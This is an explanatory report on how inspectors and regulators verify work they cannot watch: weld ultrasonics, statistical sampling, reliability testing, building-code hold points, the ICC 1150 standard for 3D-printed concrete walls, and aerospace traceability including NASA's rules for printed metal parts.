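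Ultrasonic inspectors also struggle to identify the type of flaw they have found. In a trial on bridge welds, they couldn't reliably tell flat, crack-like flaws from rounded ones such as gas pores, which are usually less dangerous, according to the National Academies' *Findings and Application*. The researchers therefore advised judging all flaws by the same limits, regardless of type.

The worst kind of miss affects every test in the same way. An ultrasonic inspector calibrates the instrument on a reference block and assumes that sound travels at the same speed in the steel under test. Hartmann (2024), FHWA's director of bridges, warns in the memo *Recommendations to Account for Acoustic Dissimilarities in Steel Ultrasonic Weld Inspection* that this assumption is wrong for some bridge steels. The beam then travels at the wrong angle, and at high probe angles it can turn into a surface wave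 and return hardly any echo from a flaw. The inspector gets no sign of this and "believes the weld is defect free". Steel mills don't have to report the speed of sound, so a whole batch of plate could have the problem without anyone knowing.

Hartmann also mentions three American bridges that closed between 2021 and 2024 for repairs to weld defects. The defects had probably been there since fabrication, and later close-up inspections had missed them, which shows that a bad weld can keep passing inspection long after it is made. Hartmann doesn't attribute those misses to the speed of sound, and the bridges predate current welding standards.

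Some trials of phased-array ultrasound, which uses many small elements to steer the beam, have been more encouraging. In 2024, FHWA researchers reported that it was feasible on typical bridge welds and that their inspection results correlated strongly. In a trial by Florida's transport department (FDOT), the reject rate was 7.4 percent with ordinary ultrasound, 8.7 percent with phased-array ultrasound and 9.3 percent with radiography. But radiography also found flaws that the phased-array test missed, so similar reject rates don't necessarily mean that the same welds were rejected.

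### Fifty-nine clean items

When a factory makes many similar items, an inspector can test a random sample and draw a conclusion about the rest. If a fraction *p* of the items is defective, the chance that *n* random items all turn out good is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a sample of 59, that chance is 0.95^59, or about 4.8 percent, if 5 percent of the items are defective, and less if more are defective. Statisticians therefore say that 59 clean items support "under 5 percent defective" at 95 percent confidence. Supporting "under 1 percent" takes 299 clean items. At this confidence level, dividing 3 by the defect rate gives the approximate sample size needed.

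The sampling figure only describes how often a bad lot would pass, though people often read it as a 95 percent probability that the defect rate is below the limit. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings". Calculating a probability for this particular lot also requires a judgment, made before the test, of how common defects are.

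The formula also assumes that the test finds every defect in the sample. If it finds only 80 percent of them, 59 clean results support "under 6.3 percent defective" instead of "under 5 percent." If the test can't detect the defect at all, as when ultrasound is used to check for most weak glue bonds, no number of clean results puts a limit on the defect rate. The inspector must also choose items at random, because a maker who can guess which ones will be picked may take care over only those.

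Sampling provides almost no assurance about a one-off object. When a single item passes inspection, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the defect rate is below 95 percent.

Randomly sampling the joints between layers of a printed wall can miss a single bad joint that could make the wall fail. Setting aside the damage drilling would do, suppose an inspector drills samples from 59 of a wall's 200 joints, chosen at random. If the printer stalled once and left one bad joint, the inspector would miss it about 70 percent of the time (141 in 200). The wall could still fail at that joint, even with a low average defect rate. If a log showed when the printer stalled, the inspector would know where to drill and would need only one sample.

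Defects with a shared cause limit what one night's inspection can prove about other nights. Suppose a robot makes 500 welds on Monday night and an inspector finds that 59 chosen at random are sound. That is decent evidence about all of Monday's welds, whatever might have gone wrong with them. But if a faulty gas supply or a software update can spoil a whole night's work, it is poor evidence about Tuesday's welds, because the inspector has sampled only one night. Testing one weld from each of 59 nights would take the same effort and give much better evidence about other nights.

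A shared cause sometimes makes inspection easier, because if a fault spoils every weld, testing one weld is enough to reveal it. But the test has to be able to detect that fault, and if the tests shared a blind spot like the one Hartmann describes, all 59 would miss it.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that more and more failure-free runs can eventually *reduce* the confidence a cautious assessor should have, if the assessor has little other evidence and can't rule out that the tests are related. This is because a very long run of passes is what one would expect from tests that keep repeating each other, as well as from a reliable program.

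### What process evidence adds

Suppose an inspection catches 80 percent of bad welds and never rejects a good one. A careful manufacturer makes 1,000 welds, of which 10 are bad. The inspection removes 8 of these, leaving 2 bad welds among the 992 that passed, or 0.2 percent. A careless manufacturer also makes 1,000 welds, of which 200 are bad. The same inspection removes 160 and leaves 40 among 840, or 4.8 percent. Bad welds are therefore about 24 times as common among the careless manufacturer's passed welds as among the careful one's.

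This applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. If *p* is the share of all welds that are bad (the *prior*) and *d* is the share of bad welds that the inspection catches, then the share of passed welds that are bad is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

| Bad before inspection | Bad among those that passed one inspection | Bad among those that passed three independent inspections |
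|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 0.8% |

In principle, enough inspection can make up for a bad process. Three independent inspections reduce the careless manufacturer's share of bad welds to 0.2 percent, the level the careful manufacturer reached with one. But three inspectors with the same training and the same instrument aren't independent, because they will tend to miss the same flaws, as the Purdue inspectors did. And inspection doesn't change the share of welds with a defect it can't detect.

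If there are many welds, the inspection results help estimate the prior. Florida's ordinary ultrasound rejected 7.4 percent of welds. If it caught 80 percent of bad welds and raised no false alarms, about 9 percent of all the welds were bad, as were about 2 percent of those that passed. These estimates are rough because the trial had only 54 ultrasonic tests and the 80 percent is an assumption.

A single wall has no reject rate, so the inspector has to look at what the same process produced before. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about a production method. If the method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten sound walls, the chance that the next one is bad is therefore 1/12, or about 8 percent. The robot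 would need to build 98 sound walls in a row to bring this down to 1 percent.

Even that assumes the new wall is like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a new product may differ from its predecessors in an important way nobody has seen before, and that there is no convincing measure of similarity for software. The same doubt can apply to welding, even when the procedure is properly qualified. Earlier research cited by the National Academies found that production welds may be less tough than the test welds used to qualify the procedure, because the joints have a different shape.

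The 98 earlier walls count as evidence about the printed wall only if the robot built it in much the same way. A log can help establish that, which is a large part of its usefulness here. Without a log or other process evidence, the inspector could still assume that 20 percent of such walls are bad, or 1 percent, but the result would mostly reflect that assumption.

### Failures too rare to wait for

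Some safety requirements are far stricter than 1 percent. A common one for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this still allows about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). Setting this to 5 percent gives *t* ≈ 3/λ, the same rule as for sampling. To show fewer than one failure per billion hours at 95 percent confidence, someone would have to run the system without a failure for about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to about 34 years, provided none of them failed.

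In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued against using testing to establish very low failure rates. In their example, a single copy of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior opinion, 1,000 hours without failure gives only an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours.

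Engineers cannot avoid the problem by combining several less reliable parts, because ruling out shared failures at the required level would take as long as testing the whole system. If three separately written programs vote on every output, and each fails once in a million inputs, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion, provided they fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because programmers tend to find the same problems hard.

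In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after about 20 years and thought their basic message was still valid. They denied setting a fixed numerical limit, though others often credited them with one. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but these tests raised new doubts about whether the simulation was right and whether the program judging the outputs could recognise a wrong one. Requirements had also become stricter. A planned British nuclear reactor's protection system had to fail less than once in a billion demands, compared with once in ten million for an earlier plant.

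This limit applies to testing alone, and the figures mainly concern software, including software that AI writes. People occupy buildings without anyone first testing 10,000 copies for 34 years, and most buildings stay standing.

### Getting more out of each test

Butler and Finelli accept that testing faster than real time can work for slow systems. A program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each would need about 16 days of testing to meet their standard. A flight controller handles ten inputs a second, so it would still need over a million years.

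Physical objects usually allow a better solution, which is to make them stronger than necessary. Suppose printed walls of one design are on average twice as strong as they need to be, with a standard deviation of a tenth of that average. A wall would have to be five standard deviations below average to fail under its required load. If wall strengths follow a bell curve, this happens about 3 times in 10 million, and we can calculate that without testing 10 million walls.

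However, the figure is reliable only if the bell curve holds far beyond the available data and the wall is typical of its design. If a poorly bonded layer halved a typical wall's strength, the wall would only just be able to carry the required load. Process evidence can help rule out such a layer, but a proof test at one and a half times the required load would do so more directly, because a wall with half the usual strength would almost certainly fail it. For detecting this kind of defect, a short overload test is far more informative than years of use at normal load.

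Software rarely allows overload testing, which works because strength varies smoothly and engineers know which stress to increase. According to Littlewood and Strigini, software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so there is often no stress to increase. They regard "stress testing" of software as more useful for finding bugs than for estimating reliability.

Another reply is to use process and design evidence to shorten the test. Ordinary Bayesian methods do this, but they require a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 percent confidence that the system has met its design goal. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

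*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatality to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, so the standard calculation requires 275 million miles. If the assessor is already 90 percent confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers, the requirement falls to 69 million miles. If the assessor starts with only 10 percent confidence in this, it rises to 476 million. Both figures assume the least favourable case, in which the car is either only just 100 times safer than a human driver or only just worse than one.

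Strong prior evidence cut the test to a quarter of its length, which is valuable but doesn't make 340,000 years practical. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the design goal, however long the test. The 90 percent needs a basis too, such as the record of similar systems that went through similar checks. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) makes a related objection, concluding that merely choosing Bayesian statistics doesn't justify less real-world driving.

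When a self-driving car moves to a new environment, assessors tend either to reuse its whole safety record or to discard it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving the old record partial weight. An inspector of unwatched construction would also have to decide how much the old record should count when a printer with a good summer record starts work in winter.

The level of detail in the record also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that record when a car's safety monitor was wrong but don't distinguish false alarms from missed hazards. They found that an assessor who tries to use such logs cautiously can still be dangerously optimistic.

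## Building codes: inspecting work before it is covered

Building inspectors face much the same problem as welding inspectors, because concrete hides steel and wallboard hides wiring. Building law deals with this mainly by making the builder wait for an inspection before the next trade covers the work.

Most American states and cities base their rules on the International Building Code, a model code that has no legal force until a government adopts it. Section 110 of the 2015 edition, reproduced in St. Mary's County's *Commercial Inspections*, requires work under a permit to stay "accessible and exposed" until an inspector approves it. Newer wording in a local code published on eCode360 makes the owner or the owner's agent responsible for keeping the work visible, and exempts the local government from paying to remove anything that blocks an inspection. A builder who closes up a wall too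 early may therefore have to open it again and pay for the damage. Some places have a separate procedure for work that missed its inspection, such as the "concealed construction verification" policy in a city code hosted by American Legal Publishing.

The code lists the stages at which inspectors visit. They check the foundations after the steel is in place but before the concrete is poured, and the frame after the pipes and wires are in but before the wallboard goes up. They return when the building is finished. The earlier visits are hold points, which means the builder can't continue past them without approval.

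The inspector doesn't need to have watched the work, because the nails a carpenter drove last week can still be counted at the frame inspection. Hold points let an inspector examine a building at several unfinished stages instead of once when it is finished, which greatly reduces the need for process evidence. If a robot framed a timber house overnight and left the walls open, an inspector could check it in the morning as section 110 intends. A printed wall is harder to inspect this way, because each layer covers the one below it within minutes.

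Under section 110, an inspector's approval doesn't excuse a violation, even if the work was in plain view. A builder who buried a mistake that the inspector overlooked has still broken the code. Officials can also choose not to inspect some jobs. In Virginia, no building counts as compliant until the authority approves it, but *Section 113 Inspections* of the Virginia Administrative Code lets the authority waive inspection where construction costs less than $2,500.

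### Special inspection and the shops that escape it

For work that needs more expertise or time than an ordinary visit allows, Chapter 17 of the code adds *special inspection* by a specialist, for example in concrete or welding. The owner hires the inspection agency, and the contractor generally can't. IAS's *AC291* (2025), a set of criteria for accrediting these agencies, bars them from activities that may conflict with their independence.

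Special inspection can be continuous, with the inspector present throughout the work, or periodic, with the inspector coming and going. For timber buildings in very windy areas, Chapter 17 wording posted by SEAOG, the structural engineers' association of Georgia, requires continuous inspection when workers glue together parts of the main wind-resisting structure on site, but only periodic inspection when they nail or bolt the parts. This is probably because an inspector can count nails afterwards but can't tell from a finished glued joint whether anyone cleaned the wood.

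The code treats most structural concrete similarly. Inspectors check the reinforcing steel periodically, because it stays exposed until the pour, but an inspector must be present continuously while the concrete is placed.

Even an inspector who is present throughout the work doesn't check everything. *Nuances of Special Inspections* (2026), an article by the inspection firm F&R, points out that nobody on a project knows all of the code's thousands of acceptance criteria, so people fall back on the phrase "according to code". It also distinguishes what inspectors do on site each day from what they enter in their formal reports. A building official who reads only the reports relies on a summary of what the inspector chose to look at.

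Chapter 17 normally requires special inspection while a shop fabricates structural parts such as steel trusses, but the building official can approve a shop to work without it. The official or an approved agency reviews the shop's written procedures and quality manual, then periodically audits its practices. When the job is finished, the shop certifies that its work matches the approved drawings. This is similar to Module D in EU law, where the outside assessor examines the quality system and may never test a given product.

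The exemption does not require people to do the work, so an approved shop could presumably have robots build a truss without an inspector watching. But the exemption covers only work done on the fabricator's own premises. If the same robot made the same part in the same way at a building site, the work would not be exempt.

### Houses that arrive closed

A factory can deliver a wall with its wiring and insulation already inside and both faces fixed on. California's Health and Safety Code defines factory-built housing by this feature, covering homes and components whose "concealed parts or processes of manufacture" nobody can inspect at the site before installation without disassembly, damage or destruction. Other states call this *closed construction*. California's mention of processes is useful here because it means the law covers objects that hide how they were made as well as what is inside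 them.

Hidden work in a factory-built unit is already covered when the local inspector first sees it, so states move that inspection into the factory. Typically, a state-approved third-party agency reviews the plans and the factory's quality manual, then sends inspectors to the production line. Units that pass get a label. The local official accepts the label and checks the foundation, the connections and any other work done on site. Massachusetts tells local inspectors not to re-inspect the hidden work, so they depend entirely on the factory inspection.

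In-plant inspection can be brief. Maryland's rules call for one inspection of each component. Suppose a wall panel goes through four stations, for framing, wiring, insulation and boarding, and the inspector sees it at one of them, chosen at random. The chance is three in four that no independent person saw that panel's frame before the next station started to cover it. But the inspector will have seen many other panels at the framing station, and so learns more about the production line than about any one panel, as with ultrasonic tests on one weld in ten.

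Some inspectors work remotely by video. An employee walks along the line with a phone, and the inspector asks to see particular things. This saves travel, so inspectors could check work more often, and it would work in a factory full of robots as long as a person or machine carried the camera. But the inspector sees only what the camera points at and can't tug on a bracket to check whether it is loose.

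Until now, each state has largely written its own rules for factory inspection. The 2027 model codes will refer to ICC/MBI 1205, a standard for inspecting off-site construction, and to two companion standards, according to *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) from NAHB, the American home builders' association. NAHB counted this as a win because it gives modular buildings uniform requirements. States still have to adopt the new codes before builders can rely on them.

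### A standard for printed walls

The most direct rule for automated building is ICC 1150, a standard for 3D-printed concrete walls. It became an American national standard on 15 July 2026, as Building Safety Journal's *Advancing the Future of Construction* (2026) reported. The third draft, the International Code Council's *Standard for Automated Construction Technology for 3D Printing Walls* (September 2025), contains detailed rules on testing and inspection. The committee later changed some of the wording, so the published standard may differ in places.

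Before printing a building, the company must print at least two test pieces, each 17 layers high, using the same mix, printer model and pumping equipment as on the job. Between layers 8 and 9, and again between layers 10 and 11, the printer pauses for the longest time the company will allow between layers during construction, and nobody treats the surface before it resumes. Between layers 9 and 10 it stops for at least eight hours, as it would overnight. The company then follows its own restart procedure, which may include brushing on a bonding agent, and finishes the piece.

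Technicians saw up the test pieces after at least a week. They crush small cubes to measure compressive strength, and bend at least 12 strips that have the overnight joint in their middle third. They also drill at least 24 cores through that joint and pull each one until it breaks. The chapter on testing sets no minimum result for the bending and pulling tests. The company reports the results to the project's engineer and has to show that they suit the building.

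The approach is much the same as in welding, and it makes a suspicious joint easier to judge. Suppose the printer stalled for forty minutes during an overnight print. If the company's test pieces included fifty-minute pauses, the stall was within the tested range, which is good reason to trust the joint. If their longest ordinary pause was twenty minutes, nobody has tested a joint like this one. A crew on site could have stopped the job and used the restart procedure, but an unattended printer might carry on.

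The company also has to run new tests if conditions on the project differ from the average on the test day by more than 20°F (11°C) or 20 percent humidity. A test day that averaged 75°F would cover temperatures from 55 to 95°F. Summer nights in Salida, Colorado, where robots printed the Cleora homes, are often colder than 55°F, so a printer that works through the night is more likely to leave the tested range than one that stops at dusk. The draft leaves it unclear whether a single cold night would require new tests.

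The draft requires new test pieces every year, or sooner if the company makes a "substantive change" to the material, the mix or the printing system. It defines the printing system to include the software, so a large enough update would trigger new tests, much as a new welder has to pass a test before starting. But the draft doesn't define "substantive". The inspector's checklist for the first day of printing includes the printer model, the pumping equipment and the nozzle size, but not the software version. The draft also allows the building official to accept an unmodified system without further tests, which seems to undercut the yearly requirement.

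A special inspector visits on the first day of printing and at least once a day after that. The inspector measures the height and width of the printed strips and the thickness of the wall, checks whether the wall is leaning, and records any tears or places where too little concrete came out. Someone also takes fresh material from the nozzle to test how well it flows and how much air it contains, and casts samples to crush at 7 and 28 days.

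| Type of work | When an independent inspector looks | What the inspector may never see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary timber frame | At hold points, before wallboard covers it | People doing the work, though most of the result is still visible |
| Poured structural concrete | Periodically for the steel, continuously during the pour | Some of the steel fixing, though the steel is visible until the pour |
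| Parts from an approved fabricator | At audits of the shop | The making of a particular part |
| Factory-built component in Maryland | Once in the factory | Other stages in making the same component |
| Printed wall under the 2025 draft | On the first day, then at least daily | Most layers going down, and much of the horizontal steel |

### What happens between the daily visits

Suppose a printer runs for ten hours a day and the inspector stays for one. The printer lays nine tenths of the layers with no inspector there, but their outer faces are still visible the next day, so the inspector can at least find crooked or torn layers.

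Steel is harder to check. Vertical bars stand in hollow cores inside the wall, and the September draft requires an inspector to see all of them before anyone fills the cores, which is a proper hold point. The International Code Council's *2025 ICC 1150 Permissive to mandatory verbiage revisions* (2025), a later set of wording changes, drops the word "all" from this rule, possibly by accident. Horizontal bars and the ties that connect the parts of the wall lie between layers, so the printer buries them almost at once. The inspector has to check these only if somebody is placing them during the visit. With one hour of inspection in ten, the inspector might see only a tenth of them.

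The routine tests also miss the bond between layers, the property most at risk from a stall. Samples cast from the nozzle have no layers, so the draft also requires technicians to saw at least five specimens a week from the real walls or a mock-up, each containing at least one joint. But technicians test these specimens by pressing the layers together, and layers that would pull apart easily can still do well in that test. Only the prequalification tests bend or pull the joints, so nobody has to measure how well the layers stick during normal production.

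Companies and engineers argued over how much checking was reasonable. The first draft, the International Code Council's *Standard for Automated Construction Technology for 3D Printing Walls* (2024), required tests of the fresh material before printing and again halfway through each day, while the third draft requires at least one round. In the council's *ICC Public Comments of 1st Draft of ICC 1150-202X*, Mahmut Ekenel of the American Concrete Institute wanted special inspection during mixing, printing and placing, in line with the rules for poured concrete. In a separate comment in the same document, David Langefeld of the printer maker ICON objected to the draft's reference to the building code's concrete inspection rules. He thought printing differs enough from ordinary concrete work that the reference would cause confusion and "perhaps unnecessary regulation".

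Langefeld also sat on the committee and presented the special-inspection text to it in March 2025. The members present approved the text unanimously, according to the International Code Council's *ICC IS-3DACT Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). An engineer from a printer company therefore helped decide how often printers would be checked, although officials from Virginia and from Clark County, Nevada, also voted for the text.

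ICON had also asked the committee to drop the weekly sawn specimens, calling them unnecessary given the prequalification tests and the cast samples. The requirement stayed, but a later draft let officials waive it for detached houses and townhouses of up to two storeys and 3,600 square feet, with limits on spans, loads and wind speed. That would have exempted most ordinary houses. According to the International Code Council's *IS-3DACT 1150 Standard Public Comments Received for Round #2*, Abdul Peerzada, who commented on the draft, called the exemption a "loop-hole" that defeated the purpose of the chapter, and the committee voted 7 to 5 in favour of removing it. The published standard may therefore not include it.

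After further tests, ICON also asked for a stricter rule, warning that the design method might overstate how much vertical load a printed wall can carry. It proposed cutting one strength factor from 0.80 to 0.60, which lowers the load a designer can count on by a quarter, and the committee agreed with minor edits. A margin like this partly makes up for not having observed the work.

Print logs could fill more of the gap. The draft requires a record of batching, additive doses, the time of each layer and the weather, and the engineer or the building authority can ask to see it. A forty-minute stall would show up in the layer times. But this requirement is in the section on prequalification, and the section on inspecting real walls doesn't mention logs, so a company could argue that it only has to keep them for the test pieces. Even if the rule covers the whole building, nobody is required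 to read the log.

In one case the committee let logs replace physical measurement. Where two strips of concrete run side by side, the designer needs to know how much of their height is touching, which is usually determined by cutting through them and measuring at least 15 places. A commenter proposed accepting photographs, layer measurements or digital print logs as an alternative, mainly to save time and money. The committee approved this unanimously with minor changes. The substitution is reasonable if the log contains measurements of the concrete itself and not just the printer's commands.

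### Printed homes in California

The structural rules in the International Code Council's *ICC 1150-2026 Standard for Automated Construction Technology for 3D Printing Walls* (2026) cover only Seismic Design Categories A and B, the two with the lowest earthquake risk, so the standard is of limited use in much of California. Los Angeles, for example, is in a much higher category. Even so, Los Angeles County approved its first printed home in 2026, and Sacramento has a permitted one that took 12 days to print.

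Officials there must have relied at least partly on other rules. The building code has a general clause that lets an official accept an unfamiliar material or method if the applicant shows that it is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in strength, fire resistance, durability and safety. The evidence can differ from city to city, so you can't tell much from a permit in Sacramento about what Los Angeles County checked. Under the ICC 1150 draft's minimum, a special inspector would visit a 12-day print about 12 times. An official who approves a house under the general clause can ask for more or fewer visits.

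Designers can also make a printed house easier to inspect. Fabbaloo's *Building Codes and Regulation May Determine the Future Growth* describes the routine for reinforced concrete, in which workers place the steel and pour the concrete only after an inspector has checked it. The ICC 1150 draft allows a printed wall to serve as a permanent mould for ordinary reinforced concrete. The steel stands in an open cavity until the pour, so the inspector keeps the usual hold point. The printer could work all night without hiding any structural steel, but the builder has to pay for a second wall inside the first.

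### Nobody watches human builders much either

A printer company could fairly object that inspectors see very little of what human builders do. If a crew takes five months, or about 870 working hours, to build a house and inspectors make ten half-hour visits, the inspectors are there for about 0.6 percent of the time. The special inspector who spends one hour in ten with a printer sees a far larger share of the work.

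Building officials have never required anyone to watch human builders do the work, which is a good reason not to deny a robot's work a certificate simply because no one saw it happen. The time an inspector spends on site is a poor measure of how much they know about the work. Ten short visits to a timber house at the right moments can cover most of the frame, wiring and pipes, because they are still exposed. An inspector could spend much longer watching a printed wall go up and still miss most of the horizontal steel.

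Human crews also catch some mistakes themselves. An electrician who finds a badly cut beam may tell somebody. Inspectors can't count on this, and plenty of crews hide each other's mistakes. Still, the usual inspection schedules developed on sites where several people saw the work before it was covered, which doesn't happen on an unattended site.

The printer could be programmed with hold points, stopping before it buries any steel, but the top layer stiffens during each wait, which would create another joint of the kind that worries inspectors. A tested restart procedure makes one such stop a night acceptable, but stopping at every row of ties, which can be 16 inches apart or closer, would be impractical. A camera could instead photograph each bar and tie before the next layer covers it, and the inspector could review the pictures in the morning. That would keep the steel "visible" in roughly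 the sense that section 110 intends, provided the inspector had reason to believe that the pictures were complete and genuine.

Photographs wouldn't show whether the layers had bonded. Hussain Ashoor of Ab'aad 3D Innovation proposed to the ICC 1150 committee that the printer build a full-height test piece alongside the structure, adding a layer to each in turn. Ashoor was concerned that test pieces printed separately come out weaker than real walls, but the method could also help check bonding. If the printer stalled for forty minutes, the same weak joint would probably appear in both, and technicians could pull the test piece apart without touching the house. The committee unanimously rejected the proposal, saying only that the existing language was already clear.

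## Aerospace: approved designs, approved factories and traceable records

Building inspectors can visit the site, but an airline that buys a replacement bracket usually never sees the factory, and a mill on another continent may have cast the metal years earlier. Aviation regulators therefore approve designs and factories in advance and require traceable records for the parts.

### Three separate approvals

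In the United States, Part 21 of the federal aviation rules has separate procedures for approving designs, production and individual aircraft, as eCFR's *§ 21.1 Applicability and definitions* sets out. A *type certificate* covers the design. Under section 21.31, the design includes the drawings as well as the materials and processes that determine the product's strength. If the design calls for a particular heat treatment, a part that didn't receive it doesn't conform, even if its dimensions are right.

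A *production certificate* covers the factory. Under the statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, the FAA issues one when it finds that a "duplicate" of the approved product will conform to the type certificate. The FAA must inspect a duplicate and may require tests. After that it relies mainly on the factory's quality system, so the arrangement depends on the factory making copies of the approved product.

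An *airworthiness certificate* covers one aircraft. Under section 21.183, a new aircraft from a factory with a production certificate is entitled to one without further proof, though the FAA may still inspect it. If the maker has only a type certificate, the FAA must inspect each aircraft and find that it conforms. A production certificate therefore lets evidence about the factory replace an FAA inspection of every aircraft, much as Module D does for official inspections in EU law. Amateur builders, who have no approved factory, follow a different route.

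Before a prototype is tested for a type certificate, someone has to check that it matches the drawings. Without this check, called a conformity inspection, the tests could be evidence about a different design. The applicant states in writing that the prototype conforms, and FAA inspectors can check it themselves.

*First article inspection* does a similar job at the start of production. Under the usual standard, AS9102, the manufacturer takes one of the first parts off the line, checks it against every requirement on the drawing and records each result. The manufacturer repeats the affected checks after a two-year gap in production, or after any change of material, process, factory or machine program that could alter the part. If a robot regularly rewrote its own cutting program, the manufacturer would arguably need to do a new first article inspection after each rewrite.

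Measuring a part doesn't show whether its heat treatment went well, so large aerospace companies also rely on Nadcap, a shared accreditation programme for special processes. Its auditors visit heat treaters, welders and testing laboratories, examine their equipment and procedures, and watch some of the work. This saves each customer from sending its own auditors, but the Nadcap auditors are unlikely to have been there when the shop treated any particular part.

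### One bracket, from the melt to the aircraft

Suppose an aircraft maker needs an aluminium bracket. A mill melts a batch of alloy, gives it a number, analyses its chemistry and rolls it into plate. It pulls samples of the plate apart to measure their strength and puts the results in a report under the batch number. A distributor cuts up the plate and sends a piece to a machine shop with a copy of the report.

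The machine shop cuts the bracket roughly to shape and sends it to a heat treater, whose furnace records its temperature throughout the cycle. The bracket comes back with a heat-treatment certificate. The shop finishes the machining, checks the dimensions and has a laboratory look for surface cracks. It ships the bracket with a *certificate of conformance*, a signed statement that the part meets its requirements. At the aircraft factory, a receiving inspector compares the papers with the order and may measure a few holes. A mechanic fits the bracket and signs for the work.

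The bracket has changed hands five times, and nobody has measured its strength directly because doing so would break it. A quick hardness test can catch some bad heat treatment. The remaining evidence of its strength is the mill's report on other pieces of metal, the furnace record, and a complete set of documents linking both to this bracket.

Cost is the other reason for accepting parts based on their paperwork. A large airliner has millions of parts, including fasteners. Jim Norman, NASA's director for launch services, said in 2019 that the agency is "not able to retest every single component" and therefore pays suppliers to test and certify some of them.

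Traceability also helps after a failure. If the bracket cracks in its sixth year and the cause turns out to be a faulty furnace, the records show which other brackets went through that furnace in the same week. Without them, the airline might have to replace every bracket of that type.

### Printed metal parts

The closest aerospace case to unwatched production is metal 3D printing, also called additive manufacturing. In the most common method, a laser melts a pattern into a thin layer of metal powder, and the machine spreads another layer on top and repeats this thousands of times in a closed chamber. An operator loads the powder and the build file, but nobody can see inside the part as it forms.

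NASA-STD-6030 sets out NASA's rules for printed spaceflight parts (NASA, 2021). A part is in Class A if its failure could cause a serious hazard or end the mission, and in Class C if its failure would be a minor inconvenience at most. Most other parts are in Class B. NASA has since revalidated a companion standard on the printing machines and the facilities that use them (NASA, 2026).

| Evidence NASA requires | Class A | Class B | Class C |
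|---|---|---|---|
| Non-destructive testing | Whole part, with proof that the method finds the relevant flaws | Whole part, with calibrated equipment | None |
| Trial part, cut up before production | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proof test of each part | Yes, unless NASA accepts a reason not to | Yes, unless NASA accepts a reason not to | Recommended |
| Tensile specimens in a one-off metal build | 6 | 6 | 2 |
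| Basis for acceptance | Detailed evidence for the part | Detailed evidence for the part | Certificate of conformance |

NASA also scores the risk from printing. A part gets 5 points if neither inspection nor an adequate proof test can cover all of it, and 2 or 3 points for problems such as thin walls or rough surfaces that can't be machined away. A total of 5 puts the part in the high-risk group, so a hidden channel that nobody can check is enough to put it there.

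For Class A and B parts, the manufacturer must first qualify the material process, which covers the powder, the machine settings and any later heat treatment. This qualification applies to one machine, identified by serial number, though identical machines need fewer tests. The manufacturer then prints a trial part and cuts it up for inspection. If reviewers approve the results, nobody may change any part of the process, including the electronic files, without further approval.

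Each build also includes *witness specimens*, small test pieces printed alongside the part. Technicians pull them until they break and compare their strength with earlier results. A sudden drop suggests that something went wrong with the whole build. But NASA warns that the specimens may not reveal a brief or local fault. If the laser falters for three seconds while melting the part, the specimens a few centimetres away could still be sound.

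For its more critical powder-bed parts, NASA requires one specimen as tall as the build, which technicians can examine if something unusual happens. It resembles the full-height test piece that Hussain Ashoor proposed for printed walls and the ICC 1150 committee rejected. When a high-risk Class A part can't be fully inspected, NASA also has the manufacturer evaluate one extra part for every six that fly, using the same checks as for the trial part.

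An unplanned stop counts as a defect in the process, even if the part looks fine. The manufacturer has to document it and may restart only with a procedure it has already qualified. Under that rule, a forty-minute stall in an overnight print would need an explanation before anyone accepted the part.

#### Whether sensor data can replace inspection

Many metal printers carry cameras or light sensors that monitor the melted metal. NASA said in 2021 that this data can't completely replace non-destructive testing, even if it covers every layer and the sensors have been qualified. A manufacturer that wants to accept parts on the basis of the data must first qualify the sensors much as it would an ultrasonic test. It has to understand what they physically measure, prove that the signal is causally linked to a particular defect, and show how reliably the sensors detect that defect.

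NASA does want manufacturers to collect the data. A 2022 article published by the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) recommends using the data to track how a machine changes over time. NASA also suggests using it to choose where to inspect, much as a log of stalls would show where to drill into a printed wall. *Additive Manufacturing Best Practices Report*, from the industry group AIA, likewise focuses on better inspection methods and witness specimens.

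NASA says it inspects Class A parts because no available process control can rule out every way a print can fail. This seems right for now, but it could change as knowledge improves. A manufacturer that planted hundreds of defects and found nearly all of them in the sensor data would have a good case for dropping some inspections.

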